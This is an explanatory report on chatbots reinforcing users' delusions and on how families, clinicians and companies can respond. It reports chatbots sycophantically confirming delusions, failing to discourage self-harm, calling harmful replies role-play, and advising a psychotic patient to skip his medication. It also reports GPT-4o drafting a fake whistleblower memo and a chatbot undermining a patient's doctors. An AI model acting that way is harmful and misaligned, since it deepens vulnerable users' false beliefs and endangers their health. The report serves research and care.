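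A chatbot generates each reply from the text before it. If that text contains hundreds of messages in which the chatbot says it loves the user or is conscious, another such message is a natural continuation. A model that joins such a conversation may also mistake a sincere user's messages for fiction. Qwen3.5, one of the tested models, wrote out its reasoning before it answered and often justified a harmful reply by calling the exchange role-play or creative writing.

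Longer conversation histories made GPT-5.4 less safe. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had shown it. GPT-5.4 was therefore doing more than copying the previous model.

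Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) propose in *Lost in Delusion* that a chatbot builds up "narrative debt" each time it leaves a delusional premise unchallenged. They simulated 4,200 conversations between chatbots and users in growing distress, with and without a delusion. Chatbots that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to suggest outside help when the user was deluded, but slightly more likely to when the user was only distressed. The finding is a correlation, and the researchers present narrative debt as a hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits the effect of longer histories in DelusionEval.

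GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best models in these simulations, confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, so they had few earlier confirmations to stay consistent with. The four open-weight models confirmed them in 41% to 61% of turns. But each conversation lasted only 16 turns, and each chatbot had only its own earlier replies to match, so the results can't show how GPT-5.5 would behave after a year of messages from a more sycophantic predecessor.

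Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the percentages apply only to the versions tested. More importantly, nobody measured whether a safer reply changes the user's belief. Small kept believing even after ChatGPT gave an accurate answer. A sudden change of tone may also persuade some users that the company has silenced the chatbot they knew.

### Clearing the history

Opening a new chat removes the old messages from the model's input, unless the app's memory feature brings some of them back. The effect of longer histories in DelusionEval suggests that a new chat should help. Moore and colleagues did not test memory features, but they suggest these might be one reason the original chatbots behaved so much worse than GPT-4o did when rerun.

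Summarizing the old conversation does not give the AI a fresh start. Aquilina and colleagues had four weaker models summarize the conversation before each reply. The summaries cut the odds that a reply would suggest outside help by 39% and, if anything, made the models confirm delusions more often, perhaps because the summaries repeated the delusion. A memory feature that stores a user's supposed discovery as a fact about them might have the same effect.

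Telling the same models to assess whether the user was deluded, and then write themselves advice on how to respond, worked better and made them confirm delusions less often. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise found that delusion-related language escalated substantially less when replies were adjusted to how much of it the user was currently producing.

Clearing the history also prevents a chatbot from recognizing that a user is worse today than last week. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply can look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows that someone is becoming psychotic. In May 2026 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier messages that bear on safety, so that it can recognize patterns across a conversation. It might be best to keep the warning signs and discard the persona and its theory, but no published study has tested this with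 real users.

A new chat doesn't change what the user already believes. If his first message states the discovery as fact, the new history begins with the same premise as the old one. The conversations in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues all began with an empty history, and GPT-4o still escalated many of them. In one, about vaccines, it drafted a fictional whistleblower memo and offered a fake official denial to go with it.

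### A second AI as an outside opinion

A user can ask a different chatbot instead of restarting the old one. The new chatbot has no shared history with the user and no persona to keep up. The user can also ask in private as soon as a doubt arises, and can drop the belief without admitting to another person that they were wrong. Brooks abandoned his belief this way, but only on his second attempt. On his first, he asked a leading question and got an encouraging answer.

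The evidence that consulting a second chatbot helps people in a delusional spiral is anecdotal, and no trial has tested it. In the experiments where one chatbot corrected another's false claims, the participants had no relationship with the first chatbot, and the second had instructions to rebut it.

Those instructions probably matter, because an old transcript can mislead a second AI as well as inform it. DelusionEval is the closest test of this, although its models continued each conversation as their own. Asking an AI to find the errors in a transcript pasted into a single message sets it an easier task, but a user who pastes one in and carries on talking may get replies like those in the table. A safer approach is to describe the claim briefly, leave out the first chatbot's praise, and ask what evidence would show that the claim is false.

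A leading question can also bias a chatbot against the belief. A brother who asks a chatbot whether his sister's theory is nonsense may get the agreement he wants, and she would be right to object. They could instead agree first on the chatbot, the wording and what would count as a negative answer.

Choosing the chatbot in advance also stops the user from trying one after another until one agrees. Suppose a user took conversations like those in DelusionEval to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, stopping at the first that endorsed the delusion. Grok alone did so 62% of the time, so the user would find agreement at least that often, and about 78% of the time if the four models' errors were independent.

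Agreement among several chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems. Their makers train them on much of the same text and reward similar behaviour, and models from different companies have produced similar stories about the Spiral. A chatbot's no is more informative than its yes because chatbots lean towards yes. Suppose a chatbot endorses 95% of sound discoveries and 60% of unsound ones, so it rejects 5% and 40%. Its yes multiplies the odds that a discovery is sound by only about 1.6 (95 ÷ 60), while its no divides them by 8 (40 ÷ 5). A single no should lower a user's confidence from 90% to about 53%.

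A second chatbot's opinion helps only if the user accepts that it could have answered either way. In one DelusionEval transcript, a user accuses the chatbot of being "the devil incarnate" and adds that its programmers have made it deny this. Someone who thinks this way can discount a second chatbot's denial too, much as people discount criticism from a brother they think is jealous. A second opinion is more useful when the user claims to have broken encryption, because the second chatbot can propose a test that the user can run without trusting either AI.

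## Help from family, peers and clinicians

The fullest published account of someone moving away from beliefs that a chatbot had reinforced comes from a psychiatric clinic. The staff taught the patient how chatbots work but avoided arguing about whether his chatbot was right. They also changed his medication and found people for him to spend time with. The case is encouraging, but it is hard to tell which of these steps helped, if any.

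### The patient who trusted Noah

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought coded messages in online media were guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his parents said he was becoming more secretive.

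A peer-support worker won his trust and learned that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". When the patient raised concerns about his medication, Noah agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The doctors concluded that the medication had probably seemed to fail partly because he was not taking all of it.

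They then changed his care in five ways:

1. They replaced the daily medication with long-acting injections, which soon became monthly. He accepted them as a way to avoid deciding about medication every day.
2. They asked about his relationship with Noah and named a specific harm, which was that Noah's advice to stop the medication had put his health at risk. They did not debate whether Noah was right.
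3. In weekly 45-minute sessions over four weeks, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic language models, not sentient clinicians, and can reinforce unsafe beliefs.
4. They wrote a safety plan with him. It involved deleting his chat history, turning off the chatbot's memory and using it only for brief, supervised tasks.
5. They helped him rely mainly on an in-person group for people with social anxiety, a problem he had had before the psychosis.

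Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions, though the doctors give no rating and do not say the delusions disappeared. He used the chatbot less and went to more social groups. He also began to say he was disappointed in the chatbot for "misleading" him about medication, the one point on which the team had openly criticized it.

The injections alone could explain the improvement, since he could no longer skip a daily dose. His condition closely followed how reliably he accepted them, but a patient recovering for another reason may also be more willing to have injections. The peer group may have reduced his need for Noah. Using the chatbot less may have helped mainly by exposing him to fewer arguments against treatment. Some of the improvement might have come with time anyway.

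A trial could separate these explanations by giving every patient medication and randomly assigning only some to the sessions about AI and the safety plan, since doctors could hardly withhold medication from acutely ill patients. Nobody has run such a trial. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say that even their case for injections relies on general evidence about patients who miss doses, not on evidence about patients whose chatbots tell them to skip doses.

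### Other clinical cases

Five other reports each describe one patient. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe treating a 26-year-old medical professional who believed she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a software developer who thought her husband was secretly writing her chatbot's replies. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine, then talked intensively to ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening.

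*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient, a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The last case, in *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho), is a man who used cannabis and anabolic steroids and feared that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI.

| Patient | Treatment | First result | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
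| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Antipsychotics in hospital, stimulant paused | Delusions gone by discharge after 7 days | Relapse three months later, then recovery after 3 days in hospital |
| Woman, 30 (Treuer and Incze) | Antipsychotic, better sleep, teaching about AI, less chatbot use, psychotherapy | Symptoms faded over several weeks | Worries about her marriage remained |
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Detention, olanzapine (an antipsychotic), sleeping pills, therapy, "no ChatGPT" rule | Clear improvement in two weeks | Mildly manic at the start of a second hospital stay, then recovered without olanzapine |
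| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Olanzapine and short-term sedatives, intensive care at home; parents took her phone | Manic symptoms gone in three weeks | Depression about two months after she first came to hospital; bipolar diagnosis |
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Declined | Left hospital the next day | Not reported |

All the patients known to have recovered took an antipsychotic, so these cases can't show what talking achieves by itself. The nearest evidence is the case of the man who had taken psychedelics. He refused olanzapine during his second hospital stay, and his doctors stopped it because they judged him able to make that decision. He continued with group therapy and kept improving. But he had also stopped taking psychedelics, and Shah and Morrin think drugs were a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

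The relapse is just as hard to interpret. After the 26-year-old left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred, and then lost sleep while travelling. Any of these might have contributed. Although she was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, she again came to believe she was in contact with her brother.

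Her experience with language models and good understanding of the technology did not protect her either, and IT expertise did not protect the woman who suspected her husband. Teaching about AI may still help someone who has never heard how a chatbot generates its answers. But a patient can know that a chatbot predicts text and still believe that someone is sending messages through it.

Lost sleep appears in all five cases. The man who had taken psychedelics slept about five hours in six nights, and the 13-year-old had not slept for a week. Mania can both cause insomnia and result from it, so the sleep loss may have been a symptom. Sleep is still a useful place to start, because a patient can accept help with it without admitting that the belief is false. Insomnia was the main thing the man who had taken psychedelics recognized as wrong. In the emergency department, he refused olanzapine,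 citing a chatbot's advice among his reasons, but he took a sleeping pill.

His transcript also shows how a chatbot can weaken a doctor's influence. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT replied that his state was too vast for most people and that "systems react instead of understand". This gave him a reason to discount the diagnosis. He later wrote that he had used AI reliably at home and work for years. During the episode, he wrote, he "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors".

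Published cases may also give too favourable a picture. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 sources, but most are commentaries, reviews or studies of other questions, and only a handful describe individual patients. One of these covers three autistic patients aged 14 to 30, whose histories include three hospital admissions for mania and a death by suicide.

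### What hospital records add

Psychiatrists disagree about how often they see patients with delusions about AI. The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of these patients after reading the news, but none came. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records because they thought they were seeing more of these patients.

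Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the matching notes by hand. Chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 patients (0.013% of all those searched). Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

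Danish researchers had earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their condition, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. That is about 0.07%, roughly five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish count also included eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and other problems. Both searches covered only what clinicians had written down, so they probably missed patients whom nobody had asked about AI.

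At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Most were not new to mental health care, since 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication. Bergson and colleagues also classified the part the chatbot had played:

- In 18 patients, it amplified symptoms they already had.
- In 6, it became the subject of their delusions.
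- In 3, it set off symptoms in someone who had been healthy.
- In 1, none of the categories fitted.

The researchers also had a category, "coauthor", for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges. They put no patients in this category, which closely resembles a delusional spiral. People in spirals may seldom be diagnosed with psychosis, or clinicians' notes may record too little of the conversations to tell. The raters also disagreed about one case in six. The Vanderbilt patients and the people who join support groups may therefore be largely different people, and a treatment that suits one group may not suit the other.

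For patients like those at Vanderbilt, correcting the belief alone would leave the illness untreated. If only the illness is treated, the chatbot may persuade the patient to stop treatment, as Noah did. Treating both together makes sense, with medication and sleep for the illness and some agreement about the chatbot. This is an inference from how the problem arises, since the Vanderbilt study did not compare treatments.

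### How therapy weakens a delusion

Psychological treatment can reduce conviction even in long-standing delusions, so delusions are less fixed than their usual definition implies. The best-known treatment is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for psychosis, in which a therapist helps the patient examine frightening thoughts and change the habits that sustain them. When added to standard care, it reduces delusions by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect.

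Researchers have since designed treatments for the processes that seem to keep delusions going. Trials have so far tested these treatments for paranoia, usually in people with schizophrenia or a related illness. None has tested them for beliefs formed with an AI.

| Treatment | Comparison | Reduction in conviction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| SlowMo, 8 sessions with an app | Usual care | 0.31 after 12 weeks, 0.43 after 24 weeks |
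| Feeling Safe, about 20 sessions | Befriending by the same therapists | 0.86 after 6 months |

SlowMo, a partly digital therapy for paranoia, teaches people to notice when they are thinking fast and to slow down. Garety, Ward and colleagues tested it with 361 patients in *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (2021). The trial's main outcome was overall paranoia after 24 weeks. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance and could have been due to chance. Patients also became less convinced of their paranoid beliefs, but this was a secondary result. The comparison group received no extra time with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from regular attention rather than from SlowMo's techniques.

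Patients rated from 0 to 100 how possible it was that they were mistaken about their delusion. Over the 12 weeks of treatment, this rating rose from 35 to 49 in the SlowMo group and from 35 to 40 in the usual-care group. However, SlowMo did not clearly make patients better at thinking of another explanation for their experiences, so they could become less certain of the delusion without having an alternative.

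Garety and colleagues estimated that greater openness to being wrong accounted for about 40% of SlowMo's effect on paranoia at 12 weeks and 56% at 24 weeks. Reduced worry accounted for similar shares, although the therapy didn't target worry. The shares overlap, so they can't be added, and patients may have worried less because they were already less paranoid. Patients also wrote "safer thoughts" to read on their phones when they were afraid. In *SlowMo therapy, a new digital blended therapy for fear of harm*, 85% of 140 patients had written general coping thoughts and 76% specific alternatives to their fears.

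The Feeling Safe programme relies even less on discussing whether the delusion is true. Its designers treat persecutory delusions as beliefs about threats, sustained by worry, poor sleep, low self-confidence, hearing voices, biased reasoning and the precautions people take. Patients choose which of these to work on, usually three or four over six months. Near the end, therapists encourage them to drop their usual precautions and enter situations they fear. For example, someone who crosses the street to avoid every stranger might walk past a few and see what happens. This gives patients direct evidence of safety, so they don't have to take the therapist's word for it.

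In *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)*, Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 130 patients to the programme or to befriending. All had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months and were at least 60% sure of it. After six months, the Feeling Safe group's conviction was 10.7 points lower than the befriending group's on a scale from 0 to 100, and their delusions were 1.20 standard deviations less severe overall. Freeman and colleagues call these the largest treatment effects yet seen for persistent delusions.

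The effect on conviction looks less dramatic in points than in standard deviations. The difference was 10.7 points, or 0.86 standard deviations, which implies that patients' starting ratings had a standard deviation of only about 12 points, probably because nobody below 60% could join. The researchers planned the trial assuming a standard deviation of 20, which would have made the same difference an effect of about 0.5. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 19.8 points.

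In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, a single factual conversation with an AI lowered belief by a similar number of points, but the participants had no psychotic illness and the comparison was a chat about something trivial. The Feeling Safe trial was a harder test because it compared therapy with befriending, which was real help. The befriending therapists acted as a good friend would, listening, talking mostly about everyday subjects and not confronting the patient. In two older trials, ordinary CBT did no better than befriending by the end of treatment, although in one of them the CBT patients were doing better nine months later. This suggests that friendly company may be worth offering for its own sake, but neither comparison shows how patients would have fared without it.

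It is unclear how much of this applies to beliefs formed with an AI. The average patient in each trial was over 40, and more than half of the SlowMo patients had been in contact with mental health services for over ten years. The Vanderbilt patients were mostly in a first episode. Delusions reported after chatbot use are also more often grandiose than persecutory, and a man who enjoys believing he is a genius has little reason to join a programme that promises to make him feel safer. A therapist could still ask him how possible it is that he is mistaken, and what he would expect to happen if he were.

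### People without a psychotic illness

Many people who have been through a spiral are never diagnosed with psychosis. Yang and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Texas recruited nine of them from an online community and interviewed each for 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers say that words such as "delusion" and "psychosis" cover very different experiences. Participants often began by using the chatbot for practical tasks and came to treat it as an "intellectual authority" on subjects such as quantum physics or cryptography.

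During their spirals, participants rejected concerns from people around them, including relatives. The researchers count this as one form of "insulation from reality". One participant tried to get help analysing the spiral from the same chatbot that had caused it. The published findings include little about what ended each spiral, or whether relatives' warnings had any delayed effect. A participant might, for example, have dismissed a warning at first and remembered it later when something went wrong.

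In press accounts, Brooks, James, Nicholls and Small each stopped believing after an outside event, and none of them credits a relative's argument. Nicholls had been talking to ChatGPT from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m. when he saw Brooks on television. He told Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both men, and that he had wondered "what are the odds?" He then contacted Brooks, who brought him into the support group.

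The group belongs to the Human Line Project and meets on Discord, an online chat service. It began with four people. In 2026, CBS News reported that it and a companion group for friends and relatives had more than 300 members combined. Moderators first meet applicants on a video call. New members then write an introduction, read other people's, and quickly see how alike the stories are. Some attend meetings with their cameras and microphones off until they feel ready to speak.

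The group screens people because open access caused problems. Some people joined while still in a spiral and posted long messages about their beliefs, often written by an AI, or argued that their discoveries were real. Others arrived half convinced, went back to the chatbot and returned to the group three days later. Brooks says moderators keep in touch with people who relapse, and those who return often do so within about ten days.

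Members also push back on each other and take time to answer, which chatbots rarely do. James told NPR that he at first found it hard to have a conversation with any friction in it, because ChatGPT had never disagreed with him. Marie, a member whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, values the group because she no longer has to wonder whether her husband and friends are tired of hearing about it.

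The founders say they have most success with people who already doubt their beliefs, which limits what can be learned from the group's record. Apart from relatives, most members have left a spiral or started to, and they might have recovered without the group. People who never doubt their beliefs rarely apply. Brooks says that for every email from someone like Nicholls, he gets another from someone who insists that he was never deluded and had really discovered something. He also describes people so deep in a spiral that they no longer need ChatGPT, because they "see their delusion in everything".

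Even Dex, who moderates the group, told Harrison Dupré that he still wonders about his wife's spiral, "what is the thing that will pierce it?" He did help another member, a retired woman whose son was using methamphetamine and talking constantly to ChatGPT. Dex texted with her while her son screamed and threw things downstairs. The texting helped her to stay, but it did not change her son's beliefs.

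### Advice to families

Most current advice for relatives is to take the person's experience seriously without agreeing with the belief. Julia Sheffield, a psychologist who worked on the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" because what is happening to them is confusing. She suggests that if others acknowledge that experience, these people may begin to rely on clinicians and family for answers instead of AI. If someone believes they are being followed, a relative might say, "I can see how frightening this is," which is true even if no one is following them.

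Acknowledging a person's experience is different from going along with their beliefs. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary on earlier delusions about radio and television, describes therapy as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and warns clinicians not to collude with delusions. A relative who pretends to believe may calm things down for an evening but becomes another person confirming the belief.

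Noah's case suggests addressing a harm first. A person may be unwilling to discuss whether a mission is real but willing to discuss missed medication, an empty bank account or four nights without sleep. Relatives can also offer something the person already wants. The 19-year-old wanted to make fewer decisions and had long struggled with social anxiety, so monthly injections and a group for anxious people made sense to him.

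Torous, the Boston psychiatrist, told CBS News that resetting a chatbot's memory can reduce the risk of becoming attached to it. He also suggests that users take a break when they notice romantic feelings or start to think the chatbot is sentient. This advice suits users who can still notice such changes in themselves. Once someone is in a spiral, a relative may need to suggest the break and have something else ready to fill the time.

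The Human Line Project's experience suggests that timing matters. A relative who has failed to persuade someone can stay in contact, even after an argument, and have an account of a similar spiral ready to share when the person expresses doubt.

This advice is based on treatment for other delusions, a few clinical cases and the memories of people who recovered, and none of it comes from a trial with families. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, proposes adding family intervention, social support and lessons about AI to standard treatment, but this proposal is also based on what helps in disorders such as schizophrenia. The advice to avoid debate is weaker for people who are not ill, because calm, factual corrections reduce ordinary false beliefs.

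If someone has barely slept for days, stops taking essential medication or talks about suicide or violence, families should get urgent medical help rather than wait for the belief to change. They can describe these signs to a doctor without first working out what part the chatbot played.

### Persuasion and coercion

Persuasion, unlike coercion, leaves a person free to refuse. Exit counsellors stopped abducting members of high-control groups and relied on persuasion instead. Doctors may sometimes coerce psychiatric patients, but not solely because a patient holds a false belief.

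Doctors in England detained the man who had taken psychedelics under a law that permits up to 28 days of compulsory assessment and treatment when needed for a patient's health or safety or to protect others. They also barred him from using ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this restricted his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights, but defend it on the grounds that he lacked the capacity to make decisions about chatbot use at the time and that the restriction was temporary, narrow and subject to review.

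As he recovered, his doctors needed his agreement. He consented to continuing the ban on chatbots after he went home. When he later refused olanzapine, they advised him to take it but respected his decision. In the United States, the 41-year-old who feared unseen forces declined admission while still ill. His doctors could not detain him under state law because he posed no imminent threat to himself or others, and drug use seemed to explain much of his condition.

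Relatives of adults have less authority than doctors, and nobody outside the family reviews what they do. Parents may take a 13-year-old's phone, but someone who secretly deletes a spouse's account is making a decision that belongs to the spouse. If the spouse finds out, the deletion also confirms any suspicion that the family is working against them. The doctors treating the 19-year-old wanted his chat history deleted too, but they made it part of a plan that he helped write.

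A wife can refuse to take part, for example by declining to put joint savings into her husband's invention or to discuss it after midnight, because those are decisions about her own money and time. Threatening to leave unless he gives up his belief in the invention is harder to classify. She is free to leave, but the threat gives him a reason to say he has changed his mind, whether or not he has.

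## Detecting entrenchment early

Persuasion is most likely to work while a person still has doubts, as the founders of Brooks's support group say. Relatives, clinicians and companies therefore have good reason to try to notice a false belief before it becomes entrenched. Nobody appears to have published a tested way of doing this for beliefs formed with an AI. Companies and researchers mostly look for signs that accompany entrenchment, such as long hours with the AI or delusional language, but many people who show them would still change their minds given good evidence.

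### What a detector has to find

Entrenchment depends on how a belief responds to evidence, so strong belief and heavy chatbot use are not enough to show it. A mathematician can be 99% sure of a theorem and abandon it on seeing a counterexample. A programmer can spend ten hours a day with a chatbot without coming to believe anything false. Another person may be only 80% sure that a chatbot loves her, and talk to it for half an hour a day, but her belief is entrenched because she has an answer ready for every objection.

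The evidence must also be strong enough to reveal entrenchment. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her battery design works, which is odds of 9 to 1. A laboratory test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the design is faulty as if it works. Her odds should fall to 0.9 to 1, or about 47%. If she is still 85% sure, she has given the test far too little weight. But if the evidence were only a friend's vague doubt, a fall from 90% to 85% would be reasonable and would not show whether her belief was entrenched.

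### Asking the person

Psychiatrists have long asked patients how they respond to evidence against their beliefs. The Maudsley Assessment of Delusions Schedule, an interview that British researchers developed in the early 1990s, includes two questions about belief flexibility, meaning how open a person is to being wrong. The interviewer asks whether the patient could possibly be mistaken, and also describes a plausible event that would contradict the belief and asks how the patient would react. The interviewer then records whether the patient would drop the belief, become less sure of it, find a way to fit the event into it or dismiss the event.

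A relative could have asked Brooks what he would think if an independent cryptographer tested his method and it failed every time. Answering "then someone has paid him" rather than "then I've made a mistake" would suggest a more entrenched belief, even between people who are equally sure. Asking before the test also makes it harder to reject the result afterwards.

Someone who admits that anything is possible may still have an entrenched belief. The average patient in the SlowMo trial conceded some chance of being mistaken even before treatment. People may also react to a real failure differently from how they predicted. Clinicians designed these questions for patients, and nobody has checked how well they work for beliefs formed with a chatbot.

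*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers ask people after short chatbot conversations how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then follow up on their sleep and behaviour. A transcript can't replace these questions, because two people can write much the same words even if one is calm and flexible and the other is agitated and rigid.

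Relatives can also notice hours of use, secrecy and reliance, but these signs are less direct. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to look beyond how often a patient uses a chatbot and ask what the patient uses it for, how human it seems to them, how much they trust it, and whether use increases around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. Families can watch for social withdrawal and changes in mood. None of these signs proves that a person holds a false belief, and someone may hide their chatbot use simply because their friends disapprove of AI.

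### Signs in the conversation

A company can look for signs of entrenchment in a user's conversation with a chatbot, such as growing certainty, dismissed objections, claims to a special role or an announced plan to act. Dismissed objections are the most direct sign, but a sycophantic chatbot rarely objects. An entrenched user and an open-minded one can then produce almost identical transcripts, because neither has had to respond to contrary evidence.

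A chatbot could fill this gap by asking the user what result would show that their theory was wrong, then checking how they respond if that result arrives. Nobody has tested this. Existing tools mostly search what users and chatbots have already written, and even that is difficult, as the hand-checked messages in the chat-log study showed.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, report the largest search of this kind. The project, which an Anthropic researcher led, covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It had four steps:

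1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. The ratings were none, mild, moderate or severe.
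3. If a risk was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that it had taken effect, such as an action based on a false belief.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and a model summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

Of the 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 720, or 0.048%, showed signs that a distortion had taken effect (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Users told Claude things such as "you've opened my eyes". Some filed documents, ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still expressed belief rather than regret. In another 0.018% of conversations, users had taken actions that did not fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they immediately regretted.

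The 0.048% is a rate of adopted beliefs, and nobody knows how many were entrenched. A user who says Claude has opened his eyes may change his mind the next day. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound, because many people who act on a false belief never mention it in the same conversation. The ratings were also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but that would include a "mild" rating where the human chose "moderate".

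Sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting reality, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, so a detector that looks for cosmic missions or scientific breakthroughs would miss many cases. Most of these conversations escalated.

The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, conditions that might make harm more likely without being harmful themselves:

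| Factor | What it looks like when severe |
|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user treats the AI as a supreme or divine authority |
| Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the AI |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot get through the day without the AI |
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or has severely impaired judgement |

Conversations where these factors were more severe generally had more potential for harm and more signs of actual harm. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual harm. The same model rated both the factors and the harm from the same text, which may have exaggerated the links. The factors would also be poor warning signs by themselves. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300, roughly seven times as often as an adopted distortion, so most people flagged for it would need help with something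 else.

Users' ratings would mislead anyone who relied on them as a warning. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This was also true when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had made choices or judgements at odds with their own values. People chose whether to give a rating, so these conversations are not typical. But a person who is pleased with a false belief has no reason to complain about it, and a company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may reward the behaviour it should be trying to detect.

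### Change over time

A single check of users' conviction can flag the wrong person. Suppose one user's conviction goes from 90 to 60, back up to 85 and down to 50 over four weeks as she hears objections and answers to them. Another user hears the same objections, but his conviction rises from 60 to 75 to 85 to 90. A check in the first week would flag her and miss him, even though his belief is the one that evidence isn't weakening.

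Signs of entrenchment can be spread across several conversations. A man might ask about patents in one, remark in another that his wife doesn't understand, and ask for help with a resignation letter in a third. These messages are unremarkable individually, but together they may show that he is giving up his job for an invention that doesn't work. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they would have seen three fairly ordinary chats.

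Morrin and colleagues want researchers to assess each dialogue as a whole, recording when the first warning sign appears, how certainty changes from turn to turn, and whether the chatbot corrects a contradiction when someone points it out. They also propose that patients with suspected chatbot-related episodes donate their transcripts, with consent, so that researchers can link them to hospital admissions and medication changes. The linked records would show which early signs precede serious illness, which alarming transcripts alone cannot show.

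### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent detector would mostly raise false alarms if a company used it on every conversation, because true cases are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of other conversations (its specificity). Nobody has shown that a detector of entrenchment can perform this well. If the true rate is 0.048%, a million conversations would produce these results:

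| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 456 | 24 | 480 |
| Other conversations | 9,995 | 989,525 | 999,520 |
| Total | 10,451 | 989,549 | 1,000,000 |

Only 456 of the detector's 10,451 flags, about 4%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.95%.

Human review could not easily fix this. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day to illustrate the scale of a large chatbot. At that scale, the detector would flag about a million a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take nearly 11,000 people working eight-hour days. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

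A second automatic check would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would keep 433 of the true cases and only about 100 false ones, so 81% of the remaining flags would be right. But another model reading the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes. If it removed only half the false alarms, 8% of the remaining flags would be right. A useful second check therefore needs new information, such as the user's answer to a belief-flexibility question or what they write a week later.

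Relatives and clinicians have an advantage because they already have reason to worry about a particular person. If one in 20 of a clinic's patients had such a belief, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### Matching the response to the evidence

When about 22 of every 23 flags are wrong, the first response should do no harm to the people it wasn't meant for. One possible order is:

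| What the detector has found | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | The chatbot drops the praise and gives the best objection | Very low |
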